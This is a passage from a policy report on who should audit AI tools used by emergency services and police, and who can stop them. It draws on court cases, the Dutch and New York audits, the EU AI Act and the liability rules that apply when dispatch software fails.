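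The College also tells forces not to judge predictive tools by overall accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct. In the earlier example of 100,000 calls with 1,000 cardiac arrests, a model that never raised an alert would be 99% accurate but miss every cardiac arrest. The College recommends precision (positive predictive value) and recall (sensitivity) instead. Its short explanation of the two is poor because it describes correct predictions and false positives but leaves out missed cases, which are the reason to measure recall.

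For AI that writes text, the guidance suggests comparing its work with the work of staff who do the same job. For example, an expert could read a witness statement from each without knowing which one the AI wrote. The force should also run the tool several times on the same material to see whether the answers change.

A force can ask the College's Evaluation Advice and Review Panel, a group of research specialists, for help with its plans. The panel could catch a weak design before the force spends months on it. Forces don't have to consult the panel, which advises on plans but does not approve products. Under the guidance, each force also decides whether a tool is risky or complex enough to need an independent tester, and the force's own analysts may do the bias audit.

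Officers and staff should have regard to the College's professional practice, but because it is guidance rather than statute, a force can depart from it with good reason. The equality law behind the bias audit is harder to avoid. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached it when using live facial recognition.

### The Bridges judgment

South Wales Police used cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, took the force to court after he was near the cameras while shopping in December 2017 and at a protest in March 2018. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police*, the Court of Appeal held in August 2020 that the force had acted unlawfully because the rules gave officers too much freedom to choose whom to look for and where, and because the data protection assessment was inadequate.

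The third fault matters most for audits. The public sector equality duty, set out in the Equality Act 2010, requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The court held that the force had breached this duty by never taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court did not find that the software was biased.

The force said in its defence that an officer reviewed every match before anybody acted on it. The court held that this was not enough to meet the force's duty, partly because people make mistakes too. The supplier had refused to reveal details of its training data for commercial reasons. The court understood why, but held that a supplier's secrecy could not relieve a public body of its own duty.

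The force also produced figures on the people its system had matched, but these could not settle the question because the system had immediately deleted the faces of everyone it did not match. If a system scans 10,000 women and 40,000 men and raises false alarms about 20 of each, its false alarm rate is four times as high for women, but nobody can calculate that without the totals scanned. A dispatch centre that keeps only the calls its software flagged would have the same problem.

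The judgment has led to better evidence. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the face recognition software used by police in London and South Wales. It found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at the recommended threshold, but more false alarms for Black people at a lower one. A force that changed the threshold would therefore need a new test.

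The duty does not specify how to test for bias or how much is too much. Enforcement also depends on someone going to court, which Bridges could do because the police had used the cameras openly. If hidden software sent a caller to the back of a queue, the caller would not know there was anything to challenge.

### Transparency and the 2026 plans

Britain has a standard form for telling the public about such software, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. A public body describes what the tool does, why the body uses it, what data it relies on, what part people play and what the risks are. The government publishes the record online. Central government departments have had to complete these records since 2024, and the requirement later spread to some of their agencies. Police forces are exempt, but the College of Policing asks them for a report in its guidance.

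A record of prompts like Seattle's could still omit the undertriage rate, because the form calls for a description and does not require the system to pass a test.

In a January 2026 white paper on police reform, the government promised £115 million over three years for police AI and a national centre called Police.AI to develop, test and spread tools across the 43 forces in England and Wales. It also planned a public registry of the AI that forces use and how they have checked its reliability. A shared centre could run one demanding test so that each force need not design its own. Tools should still be tested on each force's own data, and the centre's independence would be doubtful if it both promoted and judged them.

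### British ambulance and fire services

Ambulance trusts and fire authorities are public bodies, so the equality duty applies to them as it does to the police. By the reasoning in Bridges, an ambulance trust that buys a tool to recognise strokes should check whether it works equally well for men and women, whatever the supplier is willing to reveal. Data protection law also requires a service to assess any high-risk processing of personal data before starting it, and this would normally include analysing emergency calls with AI.

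NHS clinical safety standards also apply to ambulance services in England, and medical device law covers some of their software. Neither the clinical standards nor the College of Policing's guidance applies to fire services. A fire service that used AI to rank incoming calls would have to consider equality and privacy, but no fire-specific rule would require it to measure how many serious fires the software missed.

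### The two systems compared

| | US federal agencies | Most US local services | Police in England and Wales | English ambulance and fire services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must test? | The agency, if it classes the use as high-impact | Nobody, unless a state law or contract says so | The force, under guidance | All must look for bias; ambulance services must also assess clinical risk |
| On which data? | Data that reflect expected real-world outcomes | No general rule | The force's own | No specific rule |
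| Who sees the result? | An internal reviewer and the official who accepts the risk; the public sees a summary | Whoever the contract names | The ethics body and chief constable; the public may see a transparency report | Mainly the service and its supplier |
| What if nobody tests? | The agency must stop using the system | Usually nothing, unless somebody sues after harm | A court can declare the use unlawful | A court can declare the use unlawful |

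The British police guidance is clearly better on test data. A US federal agency could argue that a supplier's test in another state reflected real-world outcomes, while a British force that followed its guidance would have to test the tool on its own records. The US memorandum sets stricter consequences, on paper, for failing to test. But the agency itself decides whether a use is high-impact, and several departments missed the April deadline with no public sign of a penalty.

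Britain's remedy is slower and less certain, but it does not depend on what the service thinks of its own software. Bridges lost in the lower court and won on appeal two years and eight months after he first encountered the cameras. A similar delay would be much more dangerous with a call triage tool. If a centre took 10,000 urgent calls a year and untested software wrongly lowered the priority of 1% of them, about 270 people would have waited too long by the time the court ruled.

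## Who should carry out the audit?

Under most of the rules described so far, the organisation that sells or uses a system also judges it. Such organisations know the most about the systems, but they also have the most to lose from a bad result. Outsiders can be more objective, but often cannot get the records they need. No candidate is strong on everything:

| Candidate | Knowledge | Access | Independence | Cost to the service | Duty to publish |
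|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Strong on the model, weak on local practice | Full for the model, little for outcomes | None | Low | Usually none |
| Deploying service | Strong on callers and crews, often weak on statistics | Full for calls; the contract decides the rest | Low | Staff time | Varies with local law |
| Commercial auditor | Strong on method, varies on emergencies | Whatever the client allows | Limited, because the client pays | High | Usually none |
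| University team | Strong on study design | By agreement | Fairly high, depending on funding | Low if a grant pays | None, but researchers want to publish |
| Public audit office | Strong on controls, fewer technical specialists | Often has legal powers over public bodies | High | Low | Usually strong |
| National test centre | Strong on repeated testing | The product, but few local records | High, unless it also promotes AI | Low if services share it | Depends on its founding rules |

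### The candidates

A provider can run tests that nobody else can, such as retraining a model to see whether its answers stay the same, and it can fix the faults it finds. It also hears about problems from all its customers. But it sets the test that its own product has to pass, and it may not know how a customer has installed the product.

The Dutch probation service had an installation problem of this kind. It uses OxRec, a tool that estimates a person's risk of reoffending, about 44,000 times a year to advise judges and prosecutors. In February 2026 the justice inspectorate reported that the software applied the formula for prisoners to suspects and vice versa, according to NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026). The inspectorate's announcement, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid,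 2026), says the service misjudged the risk in about a quarter of its recommendations as a result.

Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, replied that the original developers had no part in the local software and that the error changed the predicted risk by only about 1% on average. Both figures could be right. If the swap changed a quarter of the estimates by four percentage points and left the rest unchanged, the average change would be one point.

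The deploying service is better placed to catch such a mistake because it has the live system. An emergency service also has the recordings and the crews' findings, and it can keep checking for years, which few outsiders will do. The main objection to a service auditing itself is that its managers chose the system and may have praised it to their staff. NL Times reports that probation staff heard in an internal podcast that their judgement without OxRec was "as reliable as flipping a coin", which is unlikely to encourage them to question it.

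Commercial auditors may have examined many similar systems and can work to a service's deadline. But the client pays them, sets the scope and often decides whether anyone else may read the report.

University teams are the best at measuring whether a system changes outcomes. The main objection is that they are slow, as in the Copenhagen trial, whose results appeared more than a year after it ended. Universities also reward new findings, whereas a call centre needs somebody to repeat the same check after every update. Academics can still have an influence without being hired to do the audit. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Police cease using algorithm that predicts future violent behaviour* describes a Dutch police tool that one of its professors had criticised. After journalists investigated the tool, the police stopped using it and said it was unclear whether officers still used it at all.

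A public audit office can often demand documents by law, has nothing to sell and normally publishes its findings. City watchdogs produced some of the best public evidence on ShotSpotter. But an audit office can examine only a few systems and may check an organisation's procedures without testing its software.

A national test centre could run every product on the same secret set of calls, much as NIST does with photographs for face recognition. Services could then compare products and share the cost. However, the tests could not show how well a product would work with a particular county's callers, phone lines and staff, and suppliers might tune their products to the test.

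### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit chose systems that were in use, had a large effect on people or businesses, and carried a high risk of misuse. One matched traffic fines to addresses. Another, the police's Crime Anticipation System (CAS), divided the map into squares 125 metres wide and estimated where crimes such as burglary were likely.

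The auditors' criteria covered four areas, with ethical questions running through all of them:

- **Governance:** who is responsible, whether anyone has weighed the risks, and what any supplier has agreed to.
- **Model and data:** whether the data are complete and correct, and whether anyone checks for bias.
- **Privacy:** whether the organisation has assessed the risks and collects only the data it needs.
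- **IT controls:** who can open or change the algorithm, and whether there are backups.

The full report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022), explains that each organisation had to describe and document its safeguards. At least two auditors rated each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective, and then judged the remaining risk. A single high risk on an important point was enough for an algorithm to fail the audit.

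Three of the nine algorithms passed, and all three were technically simple. Three failed mainly on IT controls. The other three each had several problems. One of these checked passport photos, and the agency responsible had outsourced it without clear terms and could not tell whether it still worked properly. The police had not checked CAS for bias or assessed its effect on privacy. They had also collected unnecessary data, including nationality, though they did not use nationality in the calculations.

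The state secretary for digitisation promised to deal with the shortcomings. She asked officials whether the six systems that failed the audit could stay in use in the meantime, and was satisfied with their answers. The police disputed some of the findings, and the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) calls their response "particularly worrying".

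The justice minister, Dilan Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, defended CAS in a written reply to two members of parliament, published in *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (Mutluer, Van Baarle and Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, 2022). She said the auditors had rated 23 of the police's safeguards effective, and that most of the others existed but lacked proper records. She asked the police for another bias check but kept the system running. In November, she answered Mutluer and colleagues again, arguing that the auditors had applied general data protection law although the police have their own statute. She also said the auditors had tested the controls around CAS but had not evaluated CAS itself.

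The last point is correct and is the audit's main limitation. Documents and interviews could not show whether CAS predicted burglaries better than an ordinary crime map, or whether the patrols it suggested prevented any.

They also could not settle whether CAS created a feedback loop. The minister said the police had avoided one by relying mainly on crimes the public reported. But the official Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* says the model also counted known suspects living near each square. Who becomes a suspect depends partly on where the police look, and an auditor would need the records to measure how much this mattered.

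The police phased out CAS from 1 December 2025, three and a half years after the audit. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel ‘Politie stapte in stilte af van algoritme’* (van Weel, 2026), a later justice minister said that CAS had helped some teams but that its exact operational value had been unclear. Under the standards the police now use, fixing its shortcomings would have taken more effort than it was worth.

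Nobody seems to have had the job of finding out whether CAS reduced crime, even though outsiders had examined the system. The justice inspectorate had read its code in 2021 and found it clear, and students and doctoral researchers had completed more than ten studies in about four years.

The Netherlands Court of Audit returned to the subject in *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), for which seventy organisations reported 433 AI systems. They had not weighed the risks against the benefits for more than half of these systems, and had listed only 5% in the public register. The court also found that the organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk.

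### Auditing VioGén from outside

VioGén is a Spanish interior ministry system that scores the risk to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer marks 35 warning signs as present or absent, and a formula turns the answers into a risk level that influences how much police protection the woman receives.

Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, asked the ministry for information in 2018 and got a meeting only after a member of parliament helped. It offered to audit the system from the inside, confidentially and for free. The ministry welcomed the offer but never took it up, so in 2021 Eticas began an audit without the ministry's data, working with the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports survivors. *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022) reports the results.

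The interviews were the most useful part because they revealed problems that a test of the formula alone would have missed. Eticas spoke to 31 women who had been through the system, and more than 80% described problems with the questionnaire. Many had answered it just after an attack, and one had an anxiety attack during the questions and went to hospital. About 35% did not know their risk score. One woman said that police in one city refused her complaint and told her to go back to her own country. Police in another city accepted it, and VioGén rated her as high risk.

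Eticas could not establish how often VioGén underestimates danger. It had public records of 126 women who were killed between 2009 and 2019 after reporting their partners, but the records did not include their VioGén scores. Eticas instead counted a case as missed if the woman had received no protection. Courts issue protection orders, so a missing order may reflect a judge's decision rather than a low score.

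The records also left out the women who survived, so they can't be used to calculate the death rate for each score. Twenty deaths among women with a low score would be a rate of 1% if 2,000 women had that score, but 0.01% if 200,000 did. Eticas found its interviewees through the foundation's network and acknowledges that such a small sample cannot represent everyone.

The audit itself needed checking. It gives two totals for the killings it studied, 475 and 347, which would put the share of the women who had never reported their partner at 73% and 64% respectively. Eticas' web summary, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, also says that 35% of the women interviewed knew their score, whereas the full report says that 35% did not.

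Eticas still made a strong case for independent audits. Much of the earlier research came from people who had helped develop VioGén. An earlier study had also found that officers left the score unchanged 95% of the time, so the formula largely determined the decision.

Spain overhauled the system in January 2025, when it had more than 100,000 active cases, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The new version removed the lowest rating, "no appreciable risk", which Eticas says about 45% of cases had received. It is hard to know how much the audit contributed to the overhaul, because others had criticised the system too.

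### What each level of access reveals

Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs will miss serious problems. They want auditors to see the model's inner workings too, along with the code, training data, documents and results of internal tests. For a tool that sets call priorities, the levels would work roughly like this:

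| Access | What an auditor can find | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Misses, false alarms and differences between accents on the test calls | Why the tool fails, and whether its developer trained it on the test calls |
| Data and documents as well | Bad labels, leakage, missing cases, and what happened to callers | Code that does not match its description |
| Model internals as well | Programming errors, and unusual inputs that make the tool fail | Whether staff use it well and callers benefit |

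Casper and colleagues focused mainly on large general-purpose models, where access to the internals can help auditors find dangerous behaviour that ordinary questions would not trigger. For most dispatch tools, access to data and documents probably matters more. Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the bias in American health software from patients' records, without seeing inside the model. But finding OxRec's swapped formulas required comparing the installed software with its specification. Working through a few cases by hand might have been enough to reveal the error.

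Two audits of RisCanvi, which Catalan prisons use to estimate the risk that inmates will reoffend, also had different access to data. Eticas criticised the system in an audit that used data from 2015. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, who helped develop RisCanvi, objected that it had changed substantially since then, according to Euronews (2024). The audit firm Dribia obtained the justice ministry's data for 2015 to 2020 and found no "serious discriminatory biases". The later data makes Dribia's audit harder to dismiss as out of date, though it does not prove that the audit was right.

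Suppliers often refuse auditors access in order to protect trade secrets or callers' privacy. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors work at a secure site, or through an interface that runs their tests without giving them a copy of the model. An emergency service could require either arrangement in its contract.

### A trial of an assurance framework

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tried out a method that any outside auditor could use. The auditor interviews everyone from managers to the people the system affects, collects data, code and test results, and rates each stage of the project on a four-point scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The ratings cover how the team worked and what it achieved.

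They piloted it on a large company's tool for tagging documents and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. For the housing tool, which was still in testing, they interviewed seven people, including three who would use it. One of these users wanted to know how the model affected the people it was supposed to help, but had no way to find out. Some knowledge had also been lost because three teams had worked on the model. An ambulance service could easily have the same problems, and a few hours of interviews could uncover them.

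The trial did not show that auditors can use the method to judge whether a system works. The researchers collected no data on either system's performance and interviewed nobody who needed housing. An audit with no performance records seems to fit the framework's lowest grade, "inadequate access". The researchers also tested their own method, and say their evidence is only exploratory.

Six experts reviewed the framework and mostly liked it, but one could not "fathom any organization" they had worked with volunteering for an outside audit. Some warned that auditors might differ in skill and judgement, and that the resulting errors could be severe. If these experts are right, public services will probably need a legal or contractual duty to admit auditors and a way to tell which ones are competent.

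### Keeping auditors independent and competent

An outside auditor can still have a conflict of interest. PwC, which sells audit services, and NIST both helped fund the work by Kim and colleagues. The researchers disclosed this funding. It does not make their findings wrong, but it is a reason to want a second trial with different funding.

A university can have close ties to the agency whose AI system it is evaluating. The University of Washington is evaluating Seattle's use of Corti, and Michael Sayre, the Seattle medical director who co-authored the Copenhagen studies, is a professor there. The university could address doubts about its independence by saying who runs the evaluation, who pays for it and whether Sayre has any part in it.

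A few rules would help with any auditor. A public body should choose the auditor, even if the provider pays. The fee should not depend on the result, and the auditor should not also sell advice on how to pass to the same client. The contract should let the auditor publish the methods and main findings without the client's approval, as long as the auditor leaves out personal data and security weaknesses.

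Accreditation for people who audit dispatch software is less developed, and there is no public sign of an equivalent of ISO/IEC 42006 for them. An accreditor could test candidates by giving them a triage tool with ten planted faults, such as a swapped formula and a misleading label, and counting how many they find.

Canada's federal government requires more review as the stakes rise. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department answers a questionnaire that places a planned system at one of four impact levels:

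- **Level I**, for little or no impact, needs no peer review.
- **Levels II and III** need a review by at least one qualified expert.
- **Level IV**, for very high and irreversible impact, needs at least two.

The experts can come from government, a university, a non-governmental organisation or a contractor. The department must publish the review or a plain summary before launch. It can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

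A tool that diverts ambulance calls would probably belong at level III or IV, because a wrong decision can be fatal. The directive does not cover local emergency call centres, but a province or state could copy the idea and should avoid two weaknesses if it does. The department fills in the questionnaire itself, so it has the same incentive to give a low score that the Dutch auditors noticed. It also chooses the reviewers, who may read documents without testing the system on real cases.

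### A small call centre with no data staff

A centre with a dozen call-takers cannot hire a statistician, and would not have enough cases of its own to test a model. At the rate in the English study, a centre with 20,000 dispatches a year would need more than three years to handle 300 cardiac arrests. Twenty such centres together would handle that many in about two months. If the test cost $150,000 (an invented figure), each would pay $7,500.

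A state 911 office or regional ambulance authority could organise a joint audit of its call centres. It would hire one auditor, negotiate access to the model and hospital records, and give each centre a short report. Pooled results can still hide local problems, such as machinery drowning out callers' voices in a mining town, so each centre should also send a few dozen of its own difficult recordings for a separate check.

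The call centre has to do some of the work itself. A supervisor can check that the tool has the right local street names, rehearse working without it, log its mistakes and listen to a random sample of calls. If nobody has time for even that, the centre is probably not ready to use AI on emergency calls.

### A division of labour

The following division of work is a synthesis of the evidence on these candidates, and no country or standards body has adopted it. The party with the best knowledge and access carries out each check, then someone less involved examines the result.

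| Check | Who does it | Who examines the result |
|---|---|---|
| The goal, and the balance between misses and false alarms | The service, with its medical director or operational chief | The council or board, in public |
| The data and labels | The provider | An outside auditor with access to the records |
| Accuracy and transcription on a shared set of calls | The national test centre | Outside researchers, from published methods |
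| Accuracy on local calls, and whether the installed software matches its specification | An outside auditor, shared between small centres | The service and its regional authority |
| Effect on decisions and outcomes | A university team with no stake in the product | Peer reviewers |
| Error rates by group and waiting times by district | An outside auditor, using linked hospital records where possible | The public audit office or equality body |
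| Failures, attacks and fallbacks | The service and provider together, with hired security testers | An outside safety specialist |
| Updates and drift | The provider tests each update, and the service tracks outcomes | An outside auditor, once a year |
| Logs, incident reports and sampled calls | The service | The regional authority |
| Whether all these checks took place and somebody answered the findings | The public audit office | The legislature or council |

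Until a national test centre exists, the outside auditor would have to run the shared test as well. One body, such as the regional authority, should keep the full list of checks and publish which ones nobody has done. A service that can afford only one outside check should probably buy the local accuracy test and include the callers to whom it sent no ambulance.

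## Who should be able to stop a system that fails?

The people who find a fault in an AI system usually aren't the ones with the power to act on it. The Dutch police kept using their crime forecasts for three and a half years after the forecasts failed a national audit. In Seattle, the technology officer who warned the fire department in 2019 could recommend safeguards but not require them.

New York has the same problem on a larger scale. In 2023 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, made recommendations on how New York City oversees its AI. The city had only partly carried them out by April 2026, according to City & State (2026). Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city still had no complete list of its AI systems and no formal way for the public to raise concerns. The city replied that its latest annual report had listed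 a record number of tools. The comptroller cannot make the city comply, though he can publish another critical audit.

There are good reasons to separate auditing a system from deciding whether to stop it. An auditor may not know whether a call centre can cope without a tool on a given night, and staff might hide more from an auditor who could switch it off. But someone with that power should have to respond to each audit finding by a fixed date.

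### Six powers compared

| Power | Who acts, and when | On what evidence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | A regulator or public board, before the first live call | Local accuracy tests and shadow mode | The tool or the callers change afterwards |
| Purchase contract | The service, whenever the contract allows | Missed targets or unannounced updates | The service measures nothing, or cannot manage without the supplier |
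| Regulator | A national authority, before or after harm | Documents, test data, inspections and incident reports | It has too few staff, or nobody reports incidents |
| Elected council | Councillors, at budget time or after a public concern | Officials' reports, audits and hearings | Officials leave the system out or describe it wrongly |
| Courts | A judge, after somebody sues | Records and expert witnesses | Victims do not know about the AI or cannot prove that it harmed them |
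| Public funding | The body that gives the grant, usually at renewal | Audit reports | Cutting the money hurts callers, so nobody believes the threat |

The contract is potentially the fastest of these, because a service can switch off its own software without asking a judge or regulator. It is weaker when the service depends on the supplier. AMR, Seattle's ambulance contractor, is also the only ambulance provider in Multnomah County, Oregon, which spent years in a dispute with the company over slow responses. The county's *Board receives update on ambulance response times* (2025) describes four months of mediation before the two sides settled in August 2024.

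The settlement also relaxed the county's rules. Templeton (2024), in *Multnomah County ambulance provider says it has improved response times*, reports that it let AMR staff fewer ambulances with two paramedics and answer some life-threatening calls with one paramedic and a less trained colleague. That may have been a sensible way to put more ambulances on the road, and AMR said that response times improved after it hired 65 emergency medical technicians. But the county could not cancel the contract and do without AMR's ambulances. Software should be easier to drop, as long as staff have practised working without it and the contract lets the service stop paying.

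A council can act only on systems it knows about. Seattle's council asked for regular reports on the city's AI and received the first in April 2026. In its account of public safety, Seattle IT's *Artificial Intelligence Usage Report* (2026) listed Corti as a police department tool being piloted for non-emergency calls. By then the fire department had been using Corti's prompts on live 911 medical calls for more than two years. The entry may refer to another use of the product, but a councillor who read it would have had little reason to think the software was helping to decide who got an ambulance.

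Withdrawing funding works best when the grant pays only for the tool. If a state stops a 911 centre's whole grant, the centre may have to cut call-takers, and callers will wait longer because of a fault in the software. The state 911 office could instead refuse to pay for any triage tool that lacks a current audit.

### New York's law on hiring tools

The best-studied audit mandate for AI has nothing to do with emergencies. New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that screens job applicants and candidates for promotion, and the city has enforced it since July 2023. City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers to use such a tool unless they meet these conditions:

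- An independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor may not have helped to develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.
- The employer has published a summary of the results on its website.
- Candidates who live in the city have had at least ten business days' notice.

A first violation carries a fine of up to $500, and fines rise to $1,500 for later violations. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The city can also ask a court to order compliance.

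The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 40% / 50%, or 0.8. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, unless somebody took action under another discrimination law.

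In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) and 155 students checked 391 employers for the audits and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered and don't have to tell anyone what they decided. The researchers therefore could not tell how many of the employers without a published audit were breaking the law, because some may have decided that their tools were exempt and others may not have had a tool.

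The published results looked good, with nearly all the ratios above 0.8. Employers with worse results may have kept them private, because publishing them could help somebody sue.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting 116 audits from 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. The city kept no public register, and some employers posted each new audit over the old one, erasing the earlier results. Many audits also lacked data on candidates' race or sex, which can conceal a large gap in selection rates. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.90. It also selects 90 of 300 candidates who did not give their sex. If those 90 were all men and the other 210 all women, the true ratio would be 0.69.

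In December 2025 the state comptroller called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, ineffective. The city's consumer and worker protection department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

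The department said it had seen no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. But a lack of complaints proves little when most of them never reach the department. All 32 companies in the review had already published an audit, so it could not reveal anything about companies that had published nothing. The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations nobody had complained about.

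It is unclear how much the department could have done to enforce the law. Wright and colleagues say the law gives it no power to investigate on its own initiative, while Timko and Schmidt, whose firm advises employers on these audits, report that it does allow proactive enforcement. The law's text lets the city take violations to court but does not mention inspecting software.

### What carries over to emergency services

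A law on emergency AI should specify which tools it covers, so that emergency services cannot decide this for themselves. Under New York's wording, Seattle could probably argue that its prompts are exempt because the dispatcher's own judgement counts for more. A better rule would cover any software whose output a call-taker sees before deciding how to handle a call.

Every emergency call centre should also have to file a yearly statement listing the AI tools it uses, or saying that it uses none. A missing statement would be a clear violation, and inspectors would know which centres to check. A public register should keep old audits alongside new ones so anyone can see whether a tool is getting worse.

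Inspectors should not wait for complaints, because callers may not realize that a system failed them. A caller whose ambulance comes late may blame traffic, whereas a rejected job applicant knows that an employer made a decision. Notice and choice also do little for callers, who can't wait ten days or call a different emergency service.

The miss rate for each group is a better measure for triage models than New York's impact ratio, which is unsuitable because groups of callers have different needs. If older people have more heart attacks, a good triage model will send them more ambulances, and equal selection rates would be a sign that something was wrong.

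### European market surveillance

The EU's AI Act relies on market surveillance authorities, the kind of national regulator that checks whether toys and machinery are safe. For a high-risk dispatch tool, the authority can:

- demand the provider's documentation and its training, validation and test data
- obtain the source code, if it needs the code to judge compliance and other tests have not been enough
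- order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most
- restrict or ban the system itself if the provider does not act
- require changes to a system that meets all the rules but still puts people at risk.

It can also challenge a provider's claim that a listed system is exempt, for example, if a tool recommends where to send fire crews but its provider describes it as a weather map.

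The Act also requires deployers, including emergency services, to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think it endangers people, and to tell the provider and the authority. Providers must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 if someone has died.

A police force might answer to one regulator for the software in its control room and another for the software in its domestic violence unit. For police tools that assess individuals, such as one that estimates a woman's risk of further violence, the country must appoint its data protection authority or another equally independent body. The Act lists software that classifies emergency calls separately, even if it sends police, so a country can leave that software to an ordinary market surveillance authority.

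These powers are much stronger than New York City's, but they are largely untested because the duties on emergency triage tools do not start until December 2027. Each country also decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined. The biggest weakness may be missing evidence. If an ambulance service does not follow up the callers it diverts, neither the service nor the provider will learn of a death that should be reported.

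### Suing over software that nobody mentioned

A family can sue after a death, but it first has to find out what went wrong. William Yurek, 48, died of cardiac arrest in Seattle in 2021 after medics waited outside his home for a police escort. City records listed his address as dangerous because of a previous tenant. The lawsuit alleged that about 20 minutes passed between his son's first 911 call and the medics' decision to go in without the police, according to KTVZ's *Seattle to pay nearly $2M in man's death*. The city paid $1.86 million, Fortune (2023) reported.

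The family's lawyer told KUOW that they learned of the list only through the lawsuit (*Seattle settles lawsuit over 911 'blacklist'*). No AI was involved, but an AI prompt could remain hidden in the same way. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued in a discussion of Corti's prompts that a person wrongly routed away from 911 "has a right to know how it happened" (Beekman, 2026, *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure*). A service could respect that right by telling patients or their families, after any serious harm, whether software advised on the call.

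Many emergency services also have some legal immunity. In many US states, a 911 agency is liable only for gross negligence or worse. Courts may also hold that it owes a duty only to the public as a whole, unless a call-taker made a specific promise to the caller. A judge found that Seattle owed a duty of care to Pamela Hogan, who waited more than ten hours for an ambulance in 2022, according to EMS1's *AMR settles wrongful death lawsuit over Seattle woman's 10-hour ambulance wait* (2026). The ambulance company, AMR, then settled on confidential terms, so the public may never learn much of what the lawsuit uncovered.

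In England, the same software error could lead to compensation from one emergency service but not from another, because the courts have treated the services' duties of care differently. The Court of Appeal held in 2000 that an ambulance service can owe a patient a duty of care once it accepts a 999 call. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the police owed no such duty to Joanna Michael. Her former partner killed her after one force had passed her 999 call to another, which gave it a lower priority.

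Even when a service owes a duty, the family has to prove that the mistake caused the harm. Courts usually ask whether the patient would more likely than not have survived with proper care. A doctor put Yurek's chance of survival without the delay at 25%, his family's lawyer told The Seattle Times (2023). Seattle is appealing a $30.5 million verdict over the death of Antonio Mays Jr., who was shot in 2020. Paramedics drove away from a vehicle whose occupants were trying to flag them down. The city argues that Mays had only a 5–10% chance of survival whatever the paramedics did, according to EMS1's *Seattle appeals $30.5M verdict over EMS response in CHOP shooting death* (2026).

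Some courts, including those in Washington State, allow claims for a lost chance of survival. English courts generally do not in medical cases. The difference matters for AI because a tool may do a small amount of harm to many people. Suppose a tool delays help in 100 cardiac arrests and survival falls from 12% to 10%. The delay causes two more deaths, but each of the 90 bereaved families can show only a 1-in-45 chance that it made the difference. Where courts don't allow claims for a lost chance, all 90 families could lose.

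A claim against the software company may become easier in Europe. A revised EU directive on product liability explicitly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts will be able to order a company to disclose evidence. In some complex cases, they will also be able to presume that a defect caused the harm. Families will still have to suspect the software before they can make a claim.

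Lawsuits can still lead to reforms. Seattle changed its rules before it settled the Yurek case, and notes about dangerous people now expire after 365 days unless staff review and renew them. But a former manager of the city's 911 centre says he had warned about such notes (The Columbian, *Former Seattle 911 manager says he warned city about deadly dispatch problem*). An effective way to act on warnings might have prevented the death.

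### Investigating failures as transport accidents

Unlike courts, transport investigators look for causes rather than someone to hold responsible. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes and publishes its findings. It cannot ground an aircraft or order a repair, but the Department of Transportation must reply to its recommendations within 90 days. People suing for damages cannot use the board's reports as evidence, which may make witnesses more willing to talk.

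In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board on this model. England has had a similar body for health care since 2023, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which can examine ambulance services and protects what witnesses tell it. In 2025 the government announced plans to move the body's work into the Care Quality Commission, the health regulator. Staff may become less open if they believe their evidence could lead to penalties.

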